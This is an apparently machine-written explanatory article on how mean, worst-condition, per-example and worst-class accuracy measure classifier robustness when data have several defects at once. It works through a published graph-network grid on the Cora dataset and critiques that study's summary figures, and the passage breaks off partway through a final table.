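# Worst-case accuracy and average accuracy as measures of robustness when data are deficient in several ways at once

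## What are compound data deficiencies, and how is a model tested against them?

The data that machine-learning models learn from are usually flawed. Sensors fail, patients skip blood tests, annotators mislabel photographs, and some kinds of people barely appear in the records. A *data deficiency* is a defect of this sort in the data a model learns from or receives as input, and a *compound deficiency* is two or more of them at once. A model is robust to a deficiency if its predictions stay accurate despite it. To measure robustness, researchers usually take a dataset in good condition, deliberately damage it by known amounts, and record how far accuracy falls. They then summarize the results as a single number, often the average accuracy over the damaged versions or the lowest accuracy on any of them. These two numbers can give very different impressions of the same model, and what each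 one means depends a good deal on how the researchers damaged the data.

### Classifiers and accuracy

Most of these tests concern classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, say a loan application, and returns one of $K$ classes, say "will repay" or "will default". It comes out of training on a set of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the correct class, or *label*, of the input $x_i$. Researchers then score it on *test data*, further pairs that they kept out of training, since a model can do well on familiar examples merely by memorising them. *Accuracy* is the share of the $N$ test examples that the classifier gets right:

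$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. *Clean accuracy* is the share of correct predictions when no deficiency is added.

An accuracy figure should be compared with a baseline. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) give the example of two classes in a ratio of 9 to 1. A program that ignores its input and always guesses the more common class is right 90% of the time. They therefore scored their classifiers by F1 instead of accuracy. For a single class, F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct and $R$ is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. Averaged over both classes, the F1 of the program that always guesses the more common class is about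 0.47.

The floor, meaning the accuracy of always guessing the same class, matters most when the data are severely deficient. Suppose a model that chooses among seven classes falls from 88% accuracy to 30%. If the classes are equally common, constant guessing would get 14%, so the model still has some skill. But if the most common class makes up 30% of the examples, always guessing that class would also get 30%, and the model may have no skill left.

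### Classifying the nodes of a graph

Some of the fullest tests of compound deficiencies use graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. In Cora, a standard research dataset, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and the 5,278 links are citations between them. Each paper has 1,433 features that record which words it contains. The task is to classify each paper into one of seven subject areas when only some of the papers carry labels. The classifier takes a feature matrix $X$, with one row per node, and an adjacency matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a link. A graph neural network uses the links by pooling. Each layer replaces a node's list of numbers with a weighted average of its own list and its neighbours' lists, then transforms the result with weights learned in training. After one layer a node's numbers reflect its direct neighbours, and after three layers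 they reflect everything within three links. Pooling can therefore put a paper with few telling words in the right class by using evidence from the papers around it. The simplest widely used design is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?* (Wang, Kharel, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a three-layer GCN on Cora.

### Kinds of deficiency

*Severity* is how strong a deficiency is. The usual measure differs from one deficiency to the next.

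| Deficiency | What is wrong | A usual measure of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Cells in the table are blank | Share of cells removed |
| Noise | Recorded values are off, as with a misread gauge or a wrong unit | Size of the error, or share of values affected |
| Wrong labels | The recorded class is not the true one | Share of labels changed |
| Scarce labels | Inputs exist, but few have a label | Share of labels removed |
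| Class imbalance | Some classes have far fewer examples than others | Ratio of the commonest class to the rarest |
| Missing links | The graph lacks connections that exist in reality | Share of links removed |
| Too few examples | The dataset is small | Share of examples removed |

Defects in data often occur together. Wang and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a social network, where some users hide their friendships and some profiles go blank because of privacy settings or closed accounts. Suppose the company wants to sort accounts by interest, but its staff have labelled only a few hundred. Features, links and labels are then all incomplete, often for the same users. A graph neural network can normally compensate for a blank profile by pooling the profiles of that user's friends, but a user who blanked their profile may well have hidden their friendships too.

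Similarly, poor inputs can cause wrong labels. The simplest simulation of label errors flips every label with the same probability, but Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, argue that hard or ambiguous examples are mislabeled more often than easy ones. In one of their examples, a photograph of a dog loses contrast until it is little more than a silhouette, which could be mistaken for a black cat.

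### Real gaps follow patterns

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. Values are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the data, as when a sensor occasionally cuts out for reasons unrelated to its readings. They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on values the table records, as when older people are more likely to skip a question and the table lists everyone's age. They are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when patients are less likely to report their weight if it is high.

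Most tests simulate random gaps because they are easy to produce, but the gaps in real tables are mostly not random. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables, with more than 1,100 columns containing gaps, in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, which introduced the testing tool SAVAGE. For each column, they tried to predict from the other columns which entries would be blank. In 91% of the columns, the predictions reached an F1 above 0.9. If the gaps had been random, no predictor could have done better than guessing "blank" every time, which gives an F1 of only 0.18 in a column that is one-tenth blank.

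The same tactic scores 0.95 in a column that is nine-tenths blank, so the finding is most informative for columns with a modest number of gaps. Some of the pattern may also come from the questionnaires themselves, since a form that asks only employed people about their working hours leaves perfectly predictable blanks. And predicting blanks from other columns can show that they are not completely random, but not which of the other two kinds they are. The basic point still holds despite these limits. Zhu and colleagues add cases with higher stakes, such as hospital records in which a "low-risk" flag suppresses lab tests, and loan files that lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default.

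Random removal can also make a model look more robust than it is. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* that 98.7% of the feature entries in Cora are zeros, because each paper contains few of the 1,433 words used as features. An entry deleted at random is therefore almost certainly a zero. On datasets of this type, every graph method they tested continued to perform well until more than 90% of the entries were removed.

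They support this with a theorem. If each entry goes missing independently with probability $\mu$, the loss of information about the labels is at most $nd\mu\,h_2(s)$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, $d$ the number of features, $s$ the expected share of zeros and $h_2$ the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. For Cora, $h_2(0.987)$ is about 0.1 bits per deleted entry, against 1 bit for a feature that is zero half the time. But Cora has nearly 3.9 million entries, so the bound is roughly $380{,}000\,\mu$ bits, while the labels of its 2,708 papers, in seven classes, hold at most about 7,600 bits in total. Once more than 2% of entries are missing, the bound exceeds that total and no longer rules out losing all the label information, so the argument depends on the experiments.

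### Damage before training and damage at test time

If researchers damage the training data, they train a new model on each damaged version and measure how much a model can still learn from poor data. If they damage only the test data, they train one model on good data and measure how well it performs on poor inputs.

Budach and colleagues ran both arrangements on the same tables, along with a third in which they damaged both the training and test data. With blanks only in the training data, F1 fell surprisingly little for most classifiers. With blanks only in the test data, it fell faster and ended up lower than if the model had always guessed the most common class. Blanks in the test data did less harm when the training data had blanks too, probably because the researchers marked each blank with an impossible value, such as an age of −1. A model trained on damaged tables can learn to discount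 that marker, whereas a model trained on complete tables treats it as a real age.

So "half the values missing" can describe two different tests, and a model that scores 80% in one is not necessarily better than a model that scores 70% in the other. The ranking of methods can also change. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) compared ways of filling in missing values when training and test data had different shares of them. With 10% of values missing in training and 30% at test time, the paper's own method trailed the best conventional one by 1.5 percentage points on average. With 50% missing at test time, it led by 12.4 points. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (2025) covers more than 6,000 models that predict quantities, and reports that cleaning training and test data differently can change which model looks best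 and can even raise the test score.

Some published tests damage the training data, and others damage the test data. Sabella, Archetti and colleagues (2026), in *QuAIL*, corrupted about 10% of the cells in their training tables and kept the test tables clean. JENGA, an older testing library, corrupts the test data and leaves the training data clean. Wang and colleagues damaged Cora before training and retrained for every condition. Training and test data are harder to separate in a graph like Cora than in a table, because the training and test papers are in the same network, so a link cut before training may still be absent when the model classifies a test paper.

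Wrong labels in the test data are a separate problem because they distort the measurement without changing the model. Budach and colleagues found that mislabelling a further 20% of the test examples lowered classifiers' measured performance by up to about 10%.

### Accidents and attacks

These deficiencies can arise by accident, as when a sensor breaks. Someone who deliberately poisons training data picks the changes to suit a goal, such as planting a hidden trigger, and usually tries to keep them from being noticed. The field's vocabulary blurs this distinction. Wang and colleagues call their four deficiencies "attacks" (the "Feature Drop Attack", the "Node Removal Attack" and so on), although they say they are interested in ordinary defects and not in deliberate sabotage. One of the four, the "Structural Homophily Attack", is harsher than an ordinary accident because it cuts links between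 nodes of the same type, which are the links that pooling benefits from most. Zhu and colleagues use "adversarial" in another sense, for a computer search that looks for the most harmful pattern of errors a user would still consider realistic.

A model's good score on data with random gaps does not show how well it would do if a person chose where the gaps go.

### Building a test grid

To test a model against compound deficiencies, researchers choose a few severities for each deficiency, normally including zero, and test every combination. Each combination is a *condition*, and the full set is the *test grid*. Wang and colleagues removed 0, 50 or 90% of the features, of the same-type links and of the nodes. They also kept training labels for 60, 40 or 20% of the papers, which removes none, a third or two thirds of the original labels. Four deficiencies at three levels give $3^4 = 81$ conditions.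 One is the undamaged dataset, eight have a single deficiency and 72 are compound. A study that varied one deficiency at a time would cover only the first nine.

Removing the same percentage of different kinds of data can lower accuracy by very different amounts. Removing 90% of the features lowered the GCN's accuracy by less than four points, as one might expect with so many zeros among the feature values, while removing 90% of the papers lowered it by about 25 points.

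Each condition also needs several runs. The blank cells, the test examples and the network's starting weights are all chosen at random, so researchers repeat the run with different *random seeds*, the numbers that fix those choices, and average the results. On undamaged Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 87.98%, with a spread of 1.45 points between runs. In one condition with 90% of the papers removed, it was 43.33%, with a spread of 10.18 points. The spread grew partly because the test set seems to have shrunk along with the graph, to 54 papers, so that a single paper moves a run's score by nearly two points. Every accuracy reported for the GCN at that level of removal is, to within rounding, a multiple of 1/270, which is what averaging five runs on 54 test papers would produce, and 54 is a fifth of the 271 papers left.

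The number of conditions is $m^k$ for $k$ deficiencies at $m$ levels, which quickly becomes unmanageable. A fifth deficiency would have raised the 81 conditions to 243. Budach and colleagues tested each deficiency on its own, varying the share of damaged values from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, which makes eleven levels. Crossing just four deficiencies at those levels would have required 14,641 conditions, or more than 73,000 training runs with their five seeds, for each algorithm on each dataset.

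## How can clean or mean accuracy hide a collapse?

*Mean accuracy* is the plain average of a model's accuracy over a stated set of conditions. Suppose two models go through the same five conditions, with these invented scores:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No deficiency | 82% | 95% |
| Half the features missing | 81% | 94% |
| Half the links missing | 80% | 93% |
| Half the labels missing | 79% | 92% |
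| All three at once | 78% | 26% |
| **Mean** | **80%** | **80%** |

Model B is close to useless when the three deficiencies occur together, while model A loses little accuracy. Clean accuracy and mean accuracy both hide this difference, because B leads by 13 points on clean data and the two models have about the same mean.

High scores offset low ones in a mean. With $n$ conditions, a drop of $d$ points in one condition lowers the mean by $d/n$. In a grid of 81 conditions, a fall from 88% to 27% in a single condition would lower the mean by 0.75 points, about half the spread between repeated runs of the GCN on undamaged Cora. A larger test grid is more thorough, but it makes an isolated collapse harder to see in the mean.

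The mean also depends on which conditions go into it and how much each one counts. In general it is

$$\bar{a} = \sum_{c} w_c\, a_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1,$$

where $a_c$ is the accuracy in condition $c$ and $w_c$ is that condition's weight. A plain average over five conditions gives each a weight of 0.2. If the researchers never test the three deficiencies together, the last row drops out, and B now beats A by 93.5% to 80.5%. If the last row has weight $w$ and the other four share the rest equally, A's mean is $80.5 - 2.5w$ and B's is $93.5 - 67.5w$. The two are equal at $w = 0.2$. B is therefore the better model on average for a user who meets the combination less than one time in five, and the worse one for a user who meets it more often.

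### The experiment on Cora

Real scores from a study by Wang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. The study mainly tested whether large language models help graph neural networks cope with deficient data. The researchers compared a plain GCN with 13 alternatives, and then with their own method, RoGRAD, which uses a language model to write extra examples and refine the graph. They published the plain GCN's accuracy on Cora in all 81 conditions.

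For each condition, they damaged the graph and then trained a new GCN with 512 units per layer and the same training settings. They held out 20% of the papers for testing and another 20% for validation (checking progress during training).

The table below gives all 81 accuracies in percent. Row labels show the share of papers removed, then the share of same-area links removed. Column headings show the share of features removed, then the share of papers with labels.

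| Papers / links removed | 0%, 60% | 0%, 40% | 0%, 20% | 50%, 60% | 50%, 40% | 50%, 20% | 90%, 60% | 90%, 40% | 90%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 87.98 | 87.06 | 84.44 | 86.51 | 85.55 | 82.51 | 84.29 | 81.78 | 76.23 |
| 0 / 50 | 82.77 | 81.22 | 76.93 | 79.85 | 76.97 | 73.05 | 72.24 | 68.39 | 63.51 |
| 0 / 90 | 70.28 | 68.91 | 63.07 | 59.78 | 58.67 | 52.42 | 43.36 | 41.74 | 35.08 |
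| 50 / 0 | 80.30 | 80.00 | 76.59 | 76.52 | 75.33 | 70.44 | 68.59 | 65.63 | 58.81 |
| 50 / 50 | 74.96 | 72.96 | 68.37 | 68.37 | 66.82 | 60.22 | 57.41 | 54.52 | 46.82 |
| 50 / 90 | 64.37 | 65.11 | 59.11 | 50.67 | 54.07 | 49.71 | 36.30 | 33.48 | 35.26 |
| 90 / 0 | 63.33 | 58.89 | 44.07 | 49.26 | 43.33 | 38.52 | 41.85 | 36.66 | 32.22 |
| 90 / 50 | 62.96 | 62.59 | 41.11 | 46.67 | 44.07 | 36.67 | 34.81 | 30.74 | 30.37 |
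| 90 / 90 | 60.37 | 51.48 | 45.19 | 43.33 | 37.78 | 34.07 | 33.34 | 29.63 | 27.41 |

The undamaged graph is at the top left, and the graph with all four deficiencies at full strength is at the bottom right. Accuracy is below 50% in 29 of the 81 conditions. The lowest score, 27.41%, is no better than always guessing Cora's largest subject area, which holds about 30% of the papers.

The "train" column of the published table reads 0.2 in every row, which doesn't match the labelled shares of 60, 40 and 20% in the text. The researchers evidently did reduce the labelled share, though, since accuracy is lower with 20% labelled than with 60% in all 27 pairs of conditions that differ only in that share.

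### The published summary beside the grid

Wang and colleagues also summarise each method's robustness in four numbers. The GCN has a clean accuracy of 87.98%, an "Avg Acc" of 82.58%, a "Worst Acc" of 75.59% and a "Norm-AUC" (an area under the curve of accuracy against severity) of 0.833. A reader who saw only these numbers would think that the GCN loses about five points on average and about twelve at worst.

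The GCN's mean accuracy across all 81 conditions in the grid is 58.72%, nearly 24 points below the published average of 82.58%. Wang and colleagues don't report this mean, but it follows from the scores in their table, which add up to 4,756.05. The GCN reached the published average in only seven conditions and scored below the published "Worst Acc" in 63.

The reason is that the summary table's values are, according to its caption, "averaged over the four single-type attacks". Each of those four tests varies one deficiency and leaves the other three at zero. The GCN's mean over the three levels is 86.49% for labels, 86.26% for features, 80.34% for links and 77.20% for papers, and the average of these four is 82.58%. The "Worst Acc" also averages across the four tests, using the lowest score from each. Neither number includes any of the 72 compound conditions.

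The undamaged graph also counts four times, because it is the starting point of every test. It supplies four of the twelve scores behind "Avg Acc" and so has a third of the weight. In a plain mean over the grid, it has 1/81. The same table of accuracies therefore yields very different means:

| What goes into the mean | Conditions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged graph only | 1 | 87.98% |
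| Published "Avg Acc" (undamaged graph counted four times) | 9 | 82.58% |
| The same nine conditions, each counted once | 9 | 80.77% |
| Exactly one deficiency | 8 | 79.87% |
| Exactly two deficiencies | 24 | 67.91% |
| Exactly three deficiencies | 32 | 53.99% |
| All four deficiencies | 16 | 41.98% |
| Whole grid | 81 | 58.72% |

Most of the gap comes from leaving out the compound conditions. Counting the undamaged graph four times adds less than two points.

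### Which mean is the right one?

The GCN's 58.72% is a plain mean that gives all 81 conditions in the grid equal weight, which is rather pessimistic. Two of the three levels of each deficiency involve damage, so each deficiency is present in two thirds of the conditions, and all four are present in 16 of them. Few organisations have data that bad, so 58.72% should not be treated as the GCN's true average accuracy.

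Suppose instead that each deficiency occurs independently in one dataset out of ten, and that the two damaged levels are equally common. Weighting the grid this way gives a mean of 84.5%, slightly above the published average of 82.58%. The published figure is therefore a reasonable guide to average performance when a user's data are mostly sound and the defects are unrelated.

But deficiencies often have a common cause, such as a person who hides both their profile and their friendships. Suppose each deficiency still occurs in one dataset out of ten, but all four always occur together. The mean becomes $0.9 \times 87.98 + 0.1 \times 41.98$, or 83.4%, only about one point lower than when they occur independently. But a user would now meet all four deficiencies in one dataset out of ten instead of one in 10,000, and on those datasets the GCN would be right only about 42% of the time. Because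 the mean is nearly the same in both cases, the user can't tell from it which one they are in.

### Averages by total severity

Wang and colleagues report results for compound conditions in another table, where they add up the severities of the four deficiencies and average all conditions with the same total. The collapse is visible there, since the GCN's accuracy falls to 27.41% at the highest total. But accuracy can vary widely among conditions with the same total. For example, three conditions have a total of 1.56. In each, the model has labels for only 20% of the papers and has also lost 90% of the features, links, or papers. Its accuracy is 76.23% when features are missing, 63.07% when links are missing, and 44.07% when papers are missing. The table reports only the average of the three, 61.12%.

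Average accuracy can even rise as a total of this kind increases. The GCN's average is 72.63% at a total of 0.90, 77.11% at 1.00 and 78.68% at 1.16, although the researchers write that "accuracy consistently decreases as attack intensity increases". At 0.90 the graph has lost 90% of one kind of data, sometimes the papers. At 1.00 it has lost half of two kinds, which does less harm on average. Accuracy still generally falls as the total rises, but the total is a poor measure of how badly damaged a graph is.

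### A single-deficiency score in a compound claim

Wang and colleagues explain how they computed the summary and publish the grid needed to check it. Many studies do neither. The problem is their later comparison of RoGRAD with the other methods on three datasets, under the heading "Robustness under Compound Deficiencies". The other methods' scores on Cora are the same as in the earlier summary, rounded to two decimals, but the researchers no longer state in the caption that these scores come from single deficiencies. They conclude from this comparison that RoGRAD is "most robust under compound deficiencies".

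RoGRAD's average of 85.68% on Cora also comes from single deficiencies. The table of total severities gives its accuracy at totals of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.66 and 0.90, which only the undamaged graph and single deficiencies can produce. Combining these five accuracies as for the GCN gives exactly 85.68%.

The conclusion may well be right. In the table of total severities, which does include compound conditions, RoGRAD has the highest accuracy of the methods compared at every level. But its accuracy with 90% of the papers, links and features removed is 53.33%, more than 32 points below the 85.68% average in the section on compound deficiencies. A reader who took that average as RoGRAD's typical accuracy with several deficiencies at once would be badly misled.

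### Averages within a single condition

Every accuracy in the grid is itself a mean over the test examples, so a model can do well in a condition and still fail on an identifiable group of examples within it.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports several cases in which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse on new data. The paper disputes an influential earlier study that had found no such case. Clean accuracy has a reputation as a good guide to performance on new data because, when many models are trained on data from one source and tested on data from another, the most accurate models on the familiar data are usually also the most accurate on the new data. This pattern is called *accuracy on the line*.

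Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such reversals inside datasets where the average shows none. They suspected *spurious correlations*, which are patterns that help a model on its training data but have little to do with the task. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, gives the example of a model that learns to associate a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays. The model could then miss the disease at another hospital whose X-rays lack the marking.

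Their search method, OODSelect, works as follows. They train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on the familiar data and record each one's accuracy there. They then run every model on the new data and build a table $Z$, in which $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ gets example $j$ right and 0 otherwise. Finally, they search for a subset of $S$ new examples on which familiar accuracy and new accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible:

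$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^d} \ \text{corr}\!\left(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\ \tfrac{1}{S} Z s\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j s_j = S.$$

Here $d$ is the number of new examples, and $s_j$ is 1 if example $j$ is in the subset. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and improves the choice in small steps.

The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from another institution. Across all the new images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on new ones was 0.85. On a subset of 50,000 new images, 70% of the total, the correlation was −0.83, so models that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be less accurate on that subset. For random subsets of the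 same size, the correlation was 0.85.

The researchers define a reversal as a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The table below gives the largest subset that meets this definition in each dataset. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends on the order of the models but not on the size of the gaps between them.

| New data | Share of the new data in the subset | Correlation, all new data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
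|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife camera photographs | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

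Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Most of the figures don't support a claim that strong. A correlation of −0.3 is weak, since accuracy on familiar data then accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset. "Best" and "worst" also refer to rank, and the rank correlation is positive for the sketches, which are the source of the 6%, and for the slides from hospital 5. The evidence is much better for the comments, and for the chest X-rays at 50,000 images, where the rank correlation is −0.87.

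We should also expect any search of this kind to find some reversals, even without a spurious correlation, because two models can make different mistakes. Suppose that, out of 100 images, both models are right on 55, only the first is right on 25, only the second is right on 15, and neither is right on 5. The first model wins by 80% to 70%. Without the 25 images that only the first model gets right, the second wins on the remaining 75 by 93% to 73%.

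A reversal is harder to get this way across hundreds of models, since the better models would have to keep failing on the same images. Salaudeen and colleagues also chose each subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others, so the reversals aren't just quirks of particular models. For the chest X-rays, a weaker reversal remained when the two groups of models had entirely different designs. But the search and the check used images from the same patients, so it is unclear how well the pattern would carry over to the next 50,000 patients.

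The effect did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and which the researchers tested without further training. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the familiar and the new images may have been equally unlike the models' training data, or equally well represented in it. In the conference version of the abstract, they write that accuracy on the line "can be" an artifact of averaging, which fits the evidence better than the "is often" of an earlier version.

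Models with better overall performance on the chest X-rays did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. A hospital that chose its model by average accuracy could therefore end up with a worse one for these patients, and the average would not show this. This is the most useful result for a hospital because the hospital could identify these patients in advance.

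## What does "worst-case accuracy" mean?

An average can hide a sharp drop in accuracy, so many researchers also report a lowest score. Some take the minimum over conditions, some over classes or groups of people, and some over every version of a single example. Others compute several minima and average them. The results have similar names, such as "Worst Acc", "worst-class recall" and "worst-case risk", but they can differ by tens of percentage points for the same model.

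### Conditions and examples

The table below shows invented results for a model on ten test examples in four conditions. A 1 marks a correct prediction and a 0 marks a wrong one.

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deficiency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Half the features missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
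| Half the links missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| **Right in all four** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **20%** |

The mean accuracy is 62.5%. *Worst-condition accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any single condition, is 30%. *Per-example worst-case accuracy*, the share of test examples that the model gets right in every condition, is only 20%. Let $r_{ic}$ be 1 if the model gets example $i$ right in condition $c$ and 0 otherwise. Then, with $N$ examples,

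$$a_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_{ic}, \qquad A_{\text{cond}} = \min_c a_c, \qquad A_{\text{ex}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_c r_{ic}.$$

These quantities always come in the same order:

$$A_{\text{ex}} \;\le\; A_{\text{cond}} \;\le\; \bar{a}.$$

For any example, the lowest of its results across conditions is no higher than its result in any one condition $c$, so $\min_{c'} r_{ic'} \le r_{ic}$. Averaging both sides over the examples gives $A_{\text{ex}} \le a_c$. This holds for every condition, including the worst, so $A_{\text{ex}} \le A_{\text{cond}}$. A weighted average of the $a_c$ can't be lower than the smallest of them, so $A_{\text{cond}} \le \bar{a}$, whatever the weights.

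The gap between $A_{\text{ex}}$ and $A_{\text{cond}}$ depends on whether the model fails on the same examples in each condition. A model that is 90% accurate in each of three conditions has a per-example score of 90% if it fails on the same tenth of the examples every time, but 70% if it fails on a different tenth each time. The range widens with more conditions. A model with 99% accuracy in all 81 conditions of a grid could have a per-example score as low as 19%.

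Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers often report the per-example figure as *union accuracy*. Each type of attack makes small changes to an image under its own limit, for example on the largest change to any one pixel or on the total change across all pixels. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every type of attack. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a way to train such models, notes that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any one type, which is the left-hand inequality above. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, apply the same idea to training by looking for the most harmful attack on each image before averaging over the images.

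This is a sensible way to model an attacker, who can choose a different attack for each image. Worst-condition accuracy is a better description of accidental defects, because if half the links are missing from a company's network data, they are missing for all its users at once.

The per-example score is also useful when a system has to repeat a task many times without error. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 136 families of four similar, easy questions. They ran each question six times and estimated the chance that a model would be right in all of 16 attempts, four per question. If $c_j$ of the six answers to question $j$ are right, the family's score is

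$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

One wrong answer among the 24 lowers this score from 1 to 1/3, although the model's ordinary accuracy on the family is still 96%. The five best models had 96 to 98% accuracy on single attempts and averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. If their errors had been independent, that average would have been only 52% to 72%, so the errors must cluster in certain families.

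Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly in earlier trials, so the questions were not a random sample of easy ones. People also do worse on this type of score. Four people answered one question from each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right, but all four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions (63%). A per-example score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts or conditions it covers.

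### Why the Cora grid has no per-example score

A per-example score can be computed only if every condition has the same test examples. Wang and colleagues removed up to 90% of the papers in Cora, and a model can't classify a paper that is no longer in the graph. The test set appears to shrink from about 540 papers to 54, so the GCN's 87.98% on the undamaged graph and its 27.41% in the worst condition were measured on different sets of papers.

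The researchers could have avoided this by choosing a fixed set of test papers in advance and removing only other papers, but that would have changed the experiment. With 540 protected test papers, the graph would still have had about 760 papers at the highest level of removal instead of 271, and the model could have used the features and links of all of them. A fixed set of about 50 would have distorted the graph less but made the scores noisier in every condition.

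No papers are missing in 27 of the conditions, and the GCN's lowest accuracy among these is 35.08%. If the test papers were the same in all 27, the GCN's per-example score over these conditions is at most 35.08%. The score could be far lower, but the published accuracies don't show which papers the model got wrong.

The GCN was also trained separately for each condition, so even a proper per-example score would measure the training method, not a single trained model.

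### The published "Worst Acc"

The "Worst Acc" of 75.59% that Wang and colleagues give for the GCN is a *mean of single-deficiency minima*, the average of the lowest accuracies under each of $k$ deficiencies alone:

$$A_{\text{single}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k} \min_{s} a_{d,s},$$

where $a_{d,s}$ is the accuracy with deficiency $d$ at severity $s$ and no other deficiency. The GCN's four minima are 84.44% for labels, 84.29% for features, 70.28% for links and 63.33% for papers, so

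$$\frac{84.44 + 84.29 + 70.28 + 63.33}{4} = 75.585.$$

The worst-case accuracy of 75.59% is an average, not a minimum. The GCN does worse than this with 90% of the same-area links missing, and worse still with 90% of the papers missing. The average also excludes conditions that combine more than one kind of damage. The lowest accuracy in the grid is 27.41%, about 48 points below the worst-case figure. Averaging accounts for about 12 of those points, and leaving out the combined conditions accounts for the other 36.

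Here the "worst" accuracy is even higher than the mean over the whole grid, by almost 17 points. The mean of single-deficiency minima can't be lower than worst-condition accuracy over a grid that includes the same tests, but it can be above or below the grid's mean.

The published "Worst Acc" can also rise when researchers make a test harder. If Wang and colleagues had added a fifth deficiency that did not harm the GCN, the GCN's minimum accuracy under that deficiency would have been 87.98%, and its "Worst Acc" would have risen to 78.06%. Worst-condition accuracy, by contrast, can only stay the same or fall when a study adds conditions.

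The number is still a reasonable measure of how well the model performs, on average, under a severe case of one deficiency at a time. "Mean accuracy under the worst single deficiencies" would be a clumsy but much less misleading name for it.

### The worst class or group

Accuracy can also vary widely between classes within one condition. In the invented table, suppose that examples 1 to 6 belong to one class and 7 to 10 to another. With both deficiencies present, the model gets half of the first six right and none of the last four. The *recall* of a class is the share of its members that the model classifies correctly, and *worst-class accuracy*, also called worst-class recall, is the lowest of these:

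$$A_{\text{class}} = \min_k \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=k],$$

where $N_k$ is the number of test examples in class $k$. *Worst-group accuracy* is the same calculation for any other grouping, such as patients by hospital or by age band.

Overall accuracy in a condition is a weighted average of the class recalls, so worst-class accuracy can't exceed it. But worst-class accuracy can be higher or lower than the per-example score. Here worst-class accuracy is 0% in the worst condition, and the per-example score is 20%. If a model made scattered errors in every class, and different ones in each condition, the per-example score could easily be lower.

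A minimum accuracy of 0% is a serious warning, but it cannot distinguish between models that all share it. This happened in a study of another compound deficiency, class imbalance combined with wrong labels. Akhtar, J. and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained image classifiers on data in which the most common class had at least 100 times as many examples as the rarest. They replaced 20% or 40% of the training labels with random wrong ones. They then compared eight training methods, including their own, BARGE, which limits the influence of labels that conflict with the model's confident predictions.

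The table gives the lowest and highest score among the eight methods. Average recall counts every class equally, however rare it is.

| Dataset | Classes | Wrong labels | Worst-class recall | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20% | 0 to 35.57% | 43.48 to 59.55% |
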